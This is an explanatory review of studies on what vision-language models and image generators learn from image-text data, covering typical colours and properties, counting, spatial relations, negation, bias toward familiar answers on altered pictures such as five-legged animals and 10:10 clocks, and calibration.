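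Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tested 278 properties, from "is green" to "grows on trees", across 1,854 kinds of object. They started from lists that people had written when asked for the characteristics of things. These lists had gaps (people had listed teeth for tigers but not for cats), so the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the missing answers. They then trained a simple classifier for each property on a model's internal vectors and tested it on kinds of object it hadn't seen.

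Image encoders trained on image-text pairs did slightly better than text-only models. Encoders trained on images without any text did about as well as the text-only models, even on properties such as what an object is for. So a model can learn much about an object's typical properties from images alone. However, the reference answers came from GPT-4o, and the researchers checked only ten properties. They found that GPT-4o rarely missed a property that people had listed, but they didn't measure how often it added false ones.

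### Colours that stay inside the model

If encoders learn typical colours from pictures, some of that knowledge should remain when the colour is removed. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected photographs of 708 objects that each have one typical colour, turned them grey and evened out the brightness. They trained a simple classifier to predict the typical colour from an encoder's vectors, and tested it only on kinds of object absent from its training data. The classifier therefore could not just memorise that bananas are yellow, and had to use something that the vector of a grey banana shares with those of grey lemons or daffodils.

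The five encoders reached between 40% and 44% accuracy, against 14% for always guessing white, the most common colour in the set. CLIP scored 41.5% and DINOv2, which trained on images without any text, scored 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can therefore learn an object's typical colour without captions. Accuracy rose slightly with size, from 41.8% in the smallest version of DINOv2 (22 million parameters) to 48.0% in the largest (1.1 billion).

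Generative models did not always turn this information into a correct answer. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva showed the grey photographs to three of them, Molmo, mPLUG-Owl and PaliGemma, and asked for each object's typical colour. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states found the colour about equally often in all three, but the models' own answers differed greatly.

| Model | Typical colour, from internal states | Typical colour, model's answer | Object named correctly |
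|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 42.7% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 40.6% | 25.6% | 57.1% |
| PaliGemma | 43.2% | 4.1% | 61.3% |

PaliGemma scored 4.1%, worse than random guessing among ten colours, so it probably failed to follow the question. All three models often failed to name the object, which limits how well they could recall its colour. The objects may have been hard to recognise because the photographs were grey and 50 of the 708 objects were Pokémon characters. None of the three models is recent, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The results show that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn a typical property.

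*A failure of Imagination* (2026) identifies a related problem in newer models, which fail to use their visual representations when a question comes as text. Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, reduced the problem and lowered scores on general language tests by only one or two points.

### Material, state and function

*A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) used pictures to test models' knowledge of material, state and function. Its main test has 1,080 questions about 360 images, such as how many of the objects are made of wood, are breakable or need electricity. To answer, a model has to find the objects, recall which ones have the property and count them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the kind of knowledge required. For comparison, two people each answered 90 of the questions.

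| Knowledge required | Average of 12 models | Qwen2.5-VL (32B), the best of the 12 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (material, state, parts) | 23.8 | 33.6 | 58.3 |
| Category (mammal, furniture) | 31.5 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Function (use, what it needs to work) | 23.6 | 38.2 | 73.8 |
| Relation to other objects | 31.5 | 41.3 | 77.5 |

Much of the difficulty comes from counting. On average, the models' answers were within one of the right number 58% of the time but exactly right only 28% of the time. Since every question requires counting, the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores. The average model did about eight points worse on physical and functional questions than on the other two kinds.

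Models' poor results on physical properties may have little to do with missing knowledge. People also found those questions hardest, and the gap between people and models was smallest there. Some questions were also ambiguous, such as whether a knife with a steel blade and a wooden handle counts as metal. Function is a clearer weakness, since people did well on it and models did not. That fits with reporting bias, because someone captioning a kitchen photo has little reason to mention that the fridge needs electricity. But Kolari and colleagues did not compare their results with any training captions, so they can't show that omission is the cause.

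The models also made mistakes that a person would be very unlikely to make. Kolari and colleagues examined 25 questions that both the best of the 12 models and at least one person got wrong. The model made such a mistake on nine of them, for example by counting a drinking glass as a metal object. People made no such mistakes, and most of their errors came from ambiguous questions.

Newer models did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50.2% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's o3 answered 52.4%, compared with about 74% for the two people. The o3 model also seldom made such unnatural errors. Both models date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the gap may already be smaller.

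A model that has learned what is typical may still fail to recognise an exception. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models got only about 30% of counterintuitive object colours right.

Researchers have tested models on typical states less than on colour, shape, material and size. Kolari and colleagues include whether something is solid or liquid, but people also know that bananas in a shop are usually unpeeled and front doors are usually shut. A model could do well on tests of the other four properties without having learned either fact.

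## Why do counting, position, time and negation stay hard?

Counting, position, time and negation should be harder to learn from captions than typical colours are. Kamath and colleagues predicted that VLMs would do badly on all four. This held for contrastive models but less well for generative ones. By late 2026 the best models answered simple questions about position almost perfectly, but they still miscounted crowded photographs and often gave the same answer to a question and its negation.

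### Four tests

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks so that a model is given one picture and chooses between captions. The position test has 412 photographs, each of two household objects, and the captions differ only in whether one object is on, under, left of or right of the other. The time test has 200 pictures, each with one caption placing it before an event and one placing it after.

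The counting test used 507 images whose LAION captions give a number from two to ten. Each caption was shortened, for example from "background photo of three light bulbs" to "3 light bulbs", and combined with eight copies that each gave one of the other numbers. Generative models were asked for the number instead, because they did better that way.

The negation test has 800 pictures of single objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not yellow". Three of the captions negate a property that the object has, so only one is true.

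Pairs of expert annotators answered every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, which date from 2022 to 2024. The scores appeared in February 2026.

| | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| The same size, with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
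| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo (7B-D) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The OpenCLIP models, which were trained only on LAION, barely beat chance on position and time. A model that guesses usually scores between 21% and 29% on the 412 position questions, and between 43% and 57% on the 200 time questions. The small model scored 30.6% and 58.5%, just above those ranges, and most of the larger models' scores fall within them.

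Counting looks better, at 43.4% where chance is 11.1%. But the test images come from LAION, so the OpenCLIP models were probably trained on many of them, with captions that gave the right number.

On negation, OpenCLIP does much worse than guessing. Suppose the picture shows a yellow, shiny, parked car, and the true caption says that the car is not green. A model that ignores "not" compares the picture with the words "yellow", "shiny", "parked" and "green", and "green" fits worst. The better the model recognises properties, the more likely it is to pick a false caption. Consistent with this, Kamath and colleagues found that the score on negated properties was about 100% minus the score on the same properties without negation. A score of 11.5% therefore means that the model recognises properties well but ignores "not".

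### More of the same captions

To find out whether scale would help, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in network size, number of training pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and number of examples processed during training, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion). As the computing power used in training increased, error rates fell steeply on ImageNet but slowly on counting. They barely moved from about 87% on negation, and didn't fall at all on position and time.

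Kamath and colleagues conclude that these models would need an intractable amount of computing power to match people. The extrapolation proves less than it seems to, because a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes never reaches zero error. By that method, no amount of computing power would produce a perfect score on any task, including ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that such trends can break at larger scales. The slopes are better evidence, and other work supports them. In 2024, *Visual Reasoning Requires Rethinking Vision-Language Beyond Scaling* compared nearly 60 VLMs trained on up to 12.8 billion samples and found that scale improved many abilities but did little for reasoning or relations.

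The models trained on 2 billion pairs had about 25 times as many captions that describe a position as those trained on 80 million, but they were not visibly better at position. A plain shortage of examples therefore can't be the whole problem. The share of such captions may matter more than their number, because captions without position words dominate training. Or the training method may extract almost nothing from the examples it gets. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because all 32 models had the same loss and the same source of captions.

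Adding captions from other languages may not help either, even though people who speak different languages mention different things. Kamath and colleagues found that a small OpenCLIP model whose training data included web captions translated into English did worse than the English-only model on position, counting and time. They took this as a sign that speakers of every language leave this information out.

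One small model is weak evidence that people omit these details in every language. If everyone omits numbers, adding languages should barely change the counting score, but it fell by 20 points, so something else must have differed. The test may have favoured the English-only model, which trained on the dataset that the test images come from. The rise on negation, from 11.5% to 15.5%, may not show progress either, because a model that overlooks "not" also scores higher when it gets worse at recognising properties.

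### Affirmative and negated questions

NegBench, a larger test, shows the same failure to understand "not" in more detail. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, collected about 79,000 examples covering photographs, video and medical images. In the multiple-choice part, the correct caption may say what is in the picture, what is missing from it, or both, as in "A person is present in this image, but there's no fork". The missing things are plausible, such as a fork in a scene with a table.

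On VOC2007, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated. Most models tended to choose a caption that denied something visible. For a photograph of a person, the caption "No person is present in this image" scores well because it contains the word "person".

Alhamoud and colleagues also compared text encoders' vectors for 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings about each object. CLIP's vectors for the two sets overlapped. A text-only sentence encoder separated the two sets, as well as different objects, so a text encoder can distinguish affirmation from negation.

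They conclude that bigger contrastive models do no better, but their appendix is less clear-cut. It lists the largest of three CLIP models at 38% on VOC2007, the middle one at 24% and the smallest at 27%. Even 38% is poor on a four-way choice. The appendix also gives OpenAI's CLIP 16% on COCO, while the main text gives it 39%, perhaps because the benchmark has a version with fixed wording and a paraphrased one. Neither set of figures is therefore a firm basis for comparing sizes. In June 2026, *HANCLIP* (2026), which proposes a remedy, still described many models as near chance on questions that depend on negation.

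Generative models do better, though not well. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing tests, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" It kept two answers per question and swapped which one was correct. Across 20 models, accuracy fell by 29.7 points on average. The largest version of Molmo scored highest, at 74.5%, while people scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions. Nine of the eleven human errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

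Guessing would give 50%, and about half the models scored below that. Zhang and colleagues explain this, and what they call "a hint of a U-shaped scaling trend", by combining two abilities. Let *a* be the probability that a model answers the ordinary question correctly, and *h* the probability that it takes the negation into account. If it otherwise answers the ordinary question, its accuracy on the negated one is

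$$h\,a+(1-h)(1-a)$$

When *h* is zero, a model that improves from 70% to 90% on ordinary questions drops from 30% to 10% on negated ones. Its score on negated questions recovers only once *h* begins to rise.

The Cambrian family has the clearest dip, scoring 55.7% at 8 billion parameters, 50.3% at 13 billion and 59.9% at 34 billion. The explanation doesn't fit this dip, because the two smaller models did about equally well on ordinary questions (83.8% and 83.6%). By the formula, the 13-billion model must therefore have taken the negation into account less often than the 8-billion model, about 50% of the time against 58%. The models also differ in more than size. The 13-billion Cambrian model contains Vicuna, an older language model than the Llama 3 in the 8-billion version, and the same is true of VILA, the other family with a dip in the middle. Scores rose at every step in four of the seven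 families.

### How the newest models do

*Lost in Space?* (January 2026) found that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models scored close to perfect on the position test that OpenCLIP failed. The paper called simple prepositions within one picture "largely a solved problem".

Models make more errors on other tests, and the errors fall on the relations that captioners are most reluctant to state. In *SpatialChain* (October 2026), Claude 4.6 was right on 76% of 314 questions about "left of" and 83% of 327 about "right of". It scored 93% on "in front of" and 100% on both "behind" (only three questions) and "next to" (only eight). One possible explanation is that a model can often guess "in front of" from the objects involved but has to look at the image to tell left from right. Questions that involve several points of view are harder still. On the benchmark in *SATURN* (June 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and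 two Qwen3.5 models all scored about 57.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 29.8%, while guessing would give 18.8%.

How accurately models count depends on how many things there are. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to count black dots on a white background and objects in two sets of photographs. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for five of the models, without tools or step-by-step instructions.

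| | Up to 60 dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 88.9 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 92.2 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 74.4 | 24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 58.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 66.7 | 12 |

Each score comes from 50 to 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Claude Sonnet 5's 74.4% doesn't show a decline from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.3%, because they were tested on different photographs. The gap between the two Gemini models and the rest is much too large to be due to chance. The Gemini models gave the exact count about 80% of the time up to roughly 150 dots, while the weakest model fell below that accuracy after three dots.

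Models also miscount when a scene contains mirrors or windows. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, uses 546 existing photographs of real scenes in which reflections or glass change the count. If a picture appears to show five cats but one is a reflection of another, the right answer is five or four depending on the question. Each picture comes with about seven such questions per kind of object. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, got the whole set right 13.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 3.4%, against 96% for people. This measure is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole set. But even when simply counting every visible appearance, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 2.7 on average and people by 0.04.

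Progress on negation is slower. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and checked whether the answer changed. In October 2026, on two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 61% and 57% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 74% and 69%. A changed answer isn't always correct, so these figures are upper limits on how often the models handled negation correctly.

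For time, the scores from Kamath and colleagues are still the most useful, though they cover models only up to 2024. o1's score of 97% suggests that telling before from after is not a lasting obstacle, at least when a model has only two captions to choose from.

### Is the missing text to blame?

Kamath and colleagues argue that models tend to score low on counting, position, time and negation when words for them are rare in the training data, and that models trained on richer data do better. For negation, scores rise with the estimated share of training text that truly expresses absence, which is 0.1% for OpenCLIP, 1.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.2% for Molmo.

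The share of training text that describes position or time does not alone explain how well models handle them. About 4.7% of LLaVA-1.5's training text describes a position, against 2.2% of Molmo's, yet the Molmo model in the table scores 26 points higher. Part of the reason is that Molmo also trained on coordinates that people supplied by pointing at objects, which a word search doesn't count. This fits a broader version of the argument, in which the model needs the information in some form but not necessarily as prose. The results for time are harder to explain. The share of text describing time is 0.2% for OpenCLIP and 0.3% for Molmo, yet Molmo scores more than 20 points higher.

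A likely reason is that a generative model contains a language model, which has learned from ordinary text what happens before and after games, exams and weddings. If the generative model recognises unopened exam papers in an image, it can infer that the exam has not started, even if it learned nothing about time from captions.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of captions, because Molmo, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenCLIP also differ in design, loss and language model. The strongest systems are the least informative, because their builders haven't disclosed the training data. Qwen2-VL's 98.3% on position could come from better captions, from instruction data written to teach position, or from something else. Experiments that add examples of one skill and keep the rest of the model fixed are better evidence, and they do find gains. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) also changed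 only the text. Its CLIP model transferred better to other tasks when trained on complete, consistent captions generated from COCO's object labels than on human ones, but the paper's test didn't cover any of the four skills.

### Does the model see it?

If the image encoder discarded positions and numbers, better captions alone could not restore them at the next stage. Position information, though, often survives. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a signal for position inside a small Qwen2-VL model. Amplifying that signal raised accuracy on "on" and "under" from 72.7% to 91.3%, while amplifying a random direction raised it only to 76.4%. The model encoded the position but made too little use of it, much as some models fail to report a typical colour that their internal states contain.

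Jia and colleagues cite similar findings for counting, where the visual features contain the number but the model misreads it when it answers. Their own experiment points to another difficulty. People can see the number of objects at a glance up to about four. For larger numbers, children learn to touch each object, say one number per object, and give the last number as the total. A caption that says "12 crackers" gives the total but doesn't show these steps.

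The researchers therefore let the models draw numbered tags on the picture and look at the result. Tags helped four of the nine models on photographs with few objects, but the gain was clearly more than chance for only one. The tags also showed that in crowded scenes the models mostly erred by skipping objects, and that the weaker ones often tagged places where there was nothing to count. Some of these errors come from poor vision, which adding number words to captions would not directly fix.

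### Is the training method too easy?

Other researchers blame the contrastive loss, which seldom requires a model to account for "left of" or "not". Kim and Lee (2026) argue this in *Bi-MCQ* using chest X-rays. Radiology reports are full of negated statements, so scarcity doesn't explain why models trained on them still don't understand "no".

CARZero, a vision-language model, ranks X-rays by how well they match a statement. Its score is the probability that it ranks an X-ray for which the statement is true above one for which it is false, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.811 for "There is [disease]" and 0.429 for "There is no [disease]". Kim and Lee trained it further on multiple-choice questions, where it had to pick which of several affirmative, negated and mixed statements matched an X-ray, and its score on negated statements rose to 0.836. Further training with the ordinary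 contrastive loss, on the same X-rays and with both kinds of statement, left a larger gap between the affirmative and negated scores than the multiple-choice training did.

This is good evidence that the loss matters when the pictures stay the same. It is weaker evidence for Kim and Lee's view that negation is a structural problem rather than a data problem. Their method changes the text as well as the loss, because its questions put false statements about an X-ray next to true ones, which radiology reports don't do. The gains also failed to carry over to X-rays from one outside collection for two of the three models they tried. Kim and Lee cite NegBench to support the structural view, but its creators, Alhamoud and colleagues, blame a lack of negated captions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that adding such captions helped and that changing the loss helped further.

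The loss can't explain every failure, because the generative models in NegVQA learned by predicting words and still stumbled over "not".

### Is language the weak point?

Much of the evidence points to the part of the model that handles text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* attributes CLIP's trouble to the comparison between its two encoders, but a different language component clearly changes the result. LLaVA does far better than CLIP on NegBench, although it uses CLIP's image encoder. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Molmo learned from the same images and captions but contain different language models. The version with OLMo scored 38.6% on NegVQA and 75.5% on the position test, while the version with Qwen2 scored 55.3% and 87.6%.

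Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, found that models that locate objects from descriptions such as "person without skateboard" give the negating word little attention. The models process "not lying" as separate pieces, so they can register "lying" and miss "not". The researchers merged the two words into one unit and gave "not" extra weight. They also blame the scarcity of negating words, which make up about 0.08% of the words in a 400-million-pair version of LAION, and their remedy includes more negated captions.

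Text-only models also fail at negation, though their training data has no such scarcity. Yoon and colleagues asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" and models answered "Madrid". On questions without images, Llama 3.1 changed its answer only 29% of the time when the question was negated, and OLMo 3 did so 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did better on the image questions than on most of the text ones, so their difficulty with negation does not come from the images.

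Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models and found that "not" weakens the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". The models don't arrive at Paris by excluding Madrid. When confidence in Madrid is very high, the weakening is too small to change the output, so the models most often gave the same answer with and without "not" on the questions where they were most confident. Captions that mention absence more often might strengthen the effect of "not", but they would be correcting a problem inherited from the language model. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026) still listed limited attention and too few negated examples as competing explanations, and described the question as open.

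## Do models report what is typical instead of what is there?

A vision-language model can make two opposite mistakes. It can overestimate how common notable features are, because people write about them more, and conclude that most bananas are green. It can also rely too much on what is typical, because pictures and text seldom depart from it, and call a green banana in a picture yellow.

Reporting bias directly predicts that models will report unusual features too often, not typical ones. Someone who photographs a three-legged dog will probably mention the legs, whereas almost nobody writes "a four-legged dog". A model that relied on the wording of captions would therefore report three legs too often. But when shown altered pictures of familiar things, models make the opposite mistake and report what is typical.

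### Five-legged pumas

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2025 to count things in pictures that break a familiar rule, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. Image generators made the animals and logos, computer code drew the rest, and people discarded pictures that were poor or debatable. The final set had 464 pictures in seven domains, each at three sizes. The questions were worded neutrally, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas many earlier tests had put a false claim in the question.

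On unaltered pictures, all five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) named every subject and gave the right count every time. The table shows their average results on the test set, as percentages. The last column covers wrong answers that would have been right for the familiar version or, in the grids, for the surrounding pattern.

| Domain | What changed | Right | Familiar answer |
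|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | A stripe, point or similar feature | 6.13 | 92.98 |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Redrawn so that the right answer reverses | 50.87 | 49.05 |
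| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Mean | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The illusions raise the mean because they come with yes-or-no questions and half of them are in their original form, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores about 50%. Without the illusions, the mean is 11.4%. Some of the other pictures are also hard for people, who scored anywhere from about 45% to 96% under time pressure. But people count the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

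Vo and colleagues suspected that the surroundings prompted the familiar answer, because a model that recognises a striped running shoe can give the usual number of stripes without counting them. They cut the objects out of their backgrounds, or redrew the abstract pictures without the familiar setting. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points. About half of the familiar answers that disappeared became correct and the rest became other mistakes, so the models could count better than their familiar answers had shown, but still often miscounted.

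Some models reason in text before answering and control how much they write. Among these, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% and then fell. Vo and colleagues describe the decline as overthinking, but a model may also write more when a picture is hard, and this comparison can't show which explanation is right. One of these models, o3, answered 36.1% of the questions without any reasoning. Tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

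### Newer models

Vo and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Grok 4, which made the same mistakes. *CounterCount*, by Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), is a larger and more recent test. Each of its 554 pairs of generated pictures shows an ordinary subject and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears. The 16 models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose the right count out of four options for an average of 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models chose the usual number.

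Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Two smaller models with public parameters, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6% and 62.1%. A model can score high on ordinary pictures by remembering the usual number of things in them, so a high score is little evidence that it counts.

The rise from 17.05% to 49.5% between the two studies does not measure progress, because the pictures differ. Vo and colleagues mostly changed a single leg, stripe or piece, whereas *CounterCount* also includes changes as large as a giraffe with five heads. The multiple-choice format does not explain the rise, because the models still averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

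Alzahrani and colleagues also switched reasoning off by default. Switching it on for four of the open models added 3.8 points on average, so reasoning does not remove the problem for those four. The researchers did not run this comparison on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, or test the strongest models of late 2026.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found a similar drop on a wider mix of pictures, including clothing, household objects and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on altered versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. In their main test, the prompt reminded the model of the typical fact before asking about the picture, so these scores are for models under pressure to give the usual answer.

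### Present but overridden

A model might fail to report a fifth leg because it cannot detect the leg, or because it detects the leg but answers from memory. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the image encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues increased models' attention to the part of the picture they had to count, without adding information, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points. Both results suggest that the visual evidence reaches the model, although the gain in the second study is small.

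Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, also tested whether models can already see the details they get wrong, by giving them solved examples before the question. A model that had to count the legs of a three-legged peacock might first see a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the right answers. Examples cannot teach a model to see, so if they correct the error, the model probably had the ability already. The tests also covered animal colours, the shapes of road signs, and the orientation and position of objects.

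With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model, at 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only clarified the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. The smallest models gained little.

These gains may also have come from the models learning that oddities were common, since the examples mixed ordinary and altered pictures evenly wherever possible. In the counting task, the two large models' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 6 to 7 points, as it would if they had become biased toward extra legs. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to weak counting ability. Vo and colleagues got no benefit from examples. When they showed o4-mini animals with abnormal numbers of legs, it sometimes questioned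 the labels.

Showing the relevant detail more clearly helps only some models. Sun and colleagues supplied crops, enlarged panels and outlines around the altered part, without any text that gave away the answer. Crops and enlargements improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models or made their answers worse.

### Things that ought to be there

The same tendency can make a model report an object that is missing. Vo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) removed objects from scenes where they commonly appear. When asked whether the objects were there, the models often answered yes.

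On its own this is weak evidence that models report absent things that usually accompany what is in an image, because VLMs also tend to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question. Alzahrani and colleagues left such questions out of their test for that reason. The same tendency makes one result from Vo and colleagues harder to interpret. The models they tested correctly answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for every original picture, where the right answer was always "yes", but for only 25.11% of the altered ones, where it was always "no".

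*CounterCount* avoids this problem and still shows that models fail to notice missing parts more often than extra ones. When the altered picture showed something with fewer parts than usual, such as a three-legged animal, models gave the usual number in 64 to 67% of cases, compared with 22 to 36% when it showed more. These results concern parts of a single object, and models may behave differently with a separate object they expect to see, such as a fork beside a plate.

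### Ten past ten

Image generators, which also learn from image-text pairs, have a similar problem: they draw what is typical instead of what the prompt describes. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew four. The best-measured case is the clock, which advertisers and stock photographers usually set to 10:10.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When the request named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in three ways: in digits, by describing where each hand should point, and by adding a drawing of the dials to that description. Two AI models read the clocks without access to the requests, and their readings matched on 96% of the dials. The table gives percentages of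 images.

| Request | All three times right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69 |
| Times in digits | 34 | 21 |
| Hand positions in words | 30 | 18 |
| Words and a drawing | 75 | 2 |

Describing the hands worked no better than giving the time, and only the drawing made a large difference. A repeat on a second platform with 12 of the same models gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone on both platforms. Three other models set every clock to 10:10 regardless of the time requested.

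Defaulting to 10:10 and failing to draw a requested time are separate problems. Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on 24 of 27 clocks when no time was requested, yet it drew every requested time correctly when the request gave digits. Ideogram 4.5 drew 10:10 on only 6 of 27 clocks when no time was requested, but it never got a full set of requested times right without the drawing. Among the 20 current models, fewer than half of the wrong clocks drawn in response to digits showed 10:10. Many generators therefore lack a reliable link between "2:35" and the angles of two hands, in addition to defaulting to 10:10. In a few pilot images, the requested time appeared as text in the date window while the hands stayed at 10:10.

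Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, found that four older generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, placed both clock hands within 6 degrees of the correct position in fewer than 1% of images. This tolerance is one minute for the minute hand, whereas Cazzaniga allowed five minutes, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

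Güzelant and colleagues then trained an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on artificial clocks labelled with the exact angles of their hands. Its accuracy was 63 to 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. A generator can learn to draw a clock showing a given time when its training data include the exact time, which captions rarely do. The experiment does not show that better captions would be enough, because the method supplies the angles as numbers instead of words, and the training also marked where the hands were in many of the pictures.

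### A glass filled to the brim

The full wine glass is a better-known example than the clock, but it has been measured less well. Image generators reproduced the partly filled glass of stock photographs even when asked for a completely full one. In 2025, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* reported that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, while GPT-4o's glasses were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image-generation tool is impressive* also reported that ChatGPT could finally fill the glass. Neither source gives a success rate.

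At least one widely used generator could therefore draw a full wine glass by 2025, so this is no longer a general limit of the technology. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, a page that compares image generators on set prompts, still includes a glass of white wine filled level with the rim. OpenRouter's reason is that nearly every wine photograph in the training data shows a glass about a third full. That is plausible, but OpenRouter gives no count of the photographs.

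Rapidata, a company that sells human ratings, also trained Stable Diffusion to fill the glass without collecting photographs of full glasses. Raters compared pairs of the model's images and chose the one that better met a list of criteria, and training pushed the model towards their choices. After about 25,600 such judgments, the glasses were fuller. Photographs were unnecessary because some of the model's own images already showed fuller glasses than others.

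### Being right about dogs without looking

A model that reports what is typical would do less harm if it gave lower confidence for unusual pictures. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts a model's *n* answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n*ₘ in the group:

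$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them it is 90% confident and gets 72 right, or 90%. On the other 20 it is 60% confident and gets 8 right, or 40%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four percentage points.

Calibration error can miss the kind of mistake that altered pictures reveal. If two dogs in a set of 100 photographs have only three legs, a model that never looks at the legs and always answers "four" with 98% confidence is right 98 times, so its calibration error is zero. Yet it is almost certain of its wrong answers about the two three-legged dogs. To detect this, researchers have to compute calibration error separately for typical and atypical pictures.

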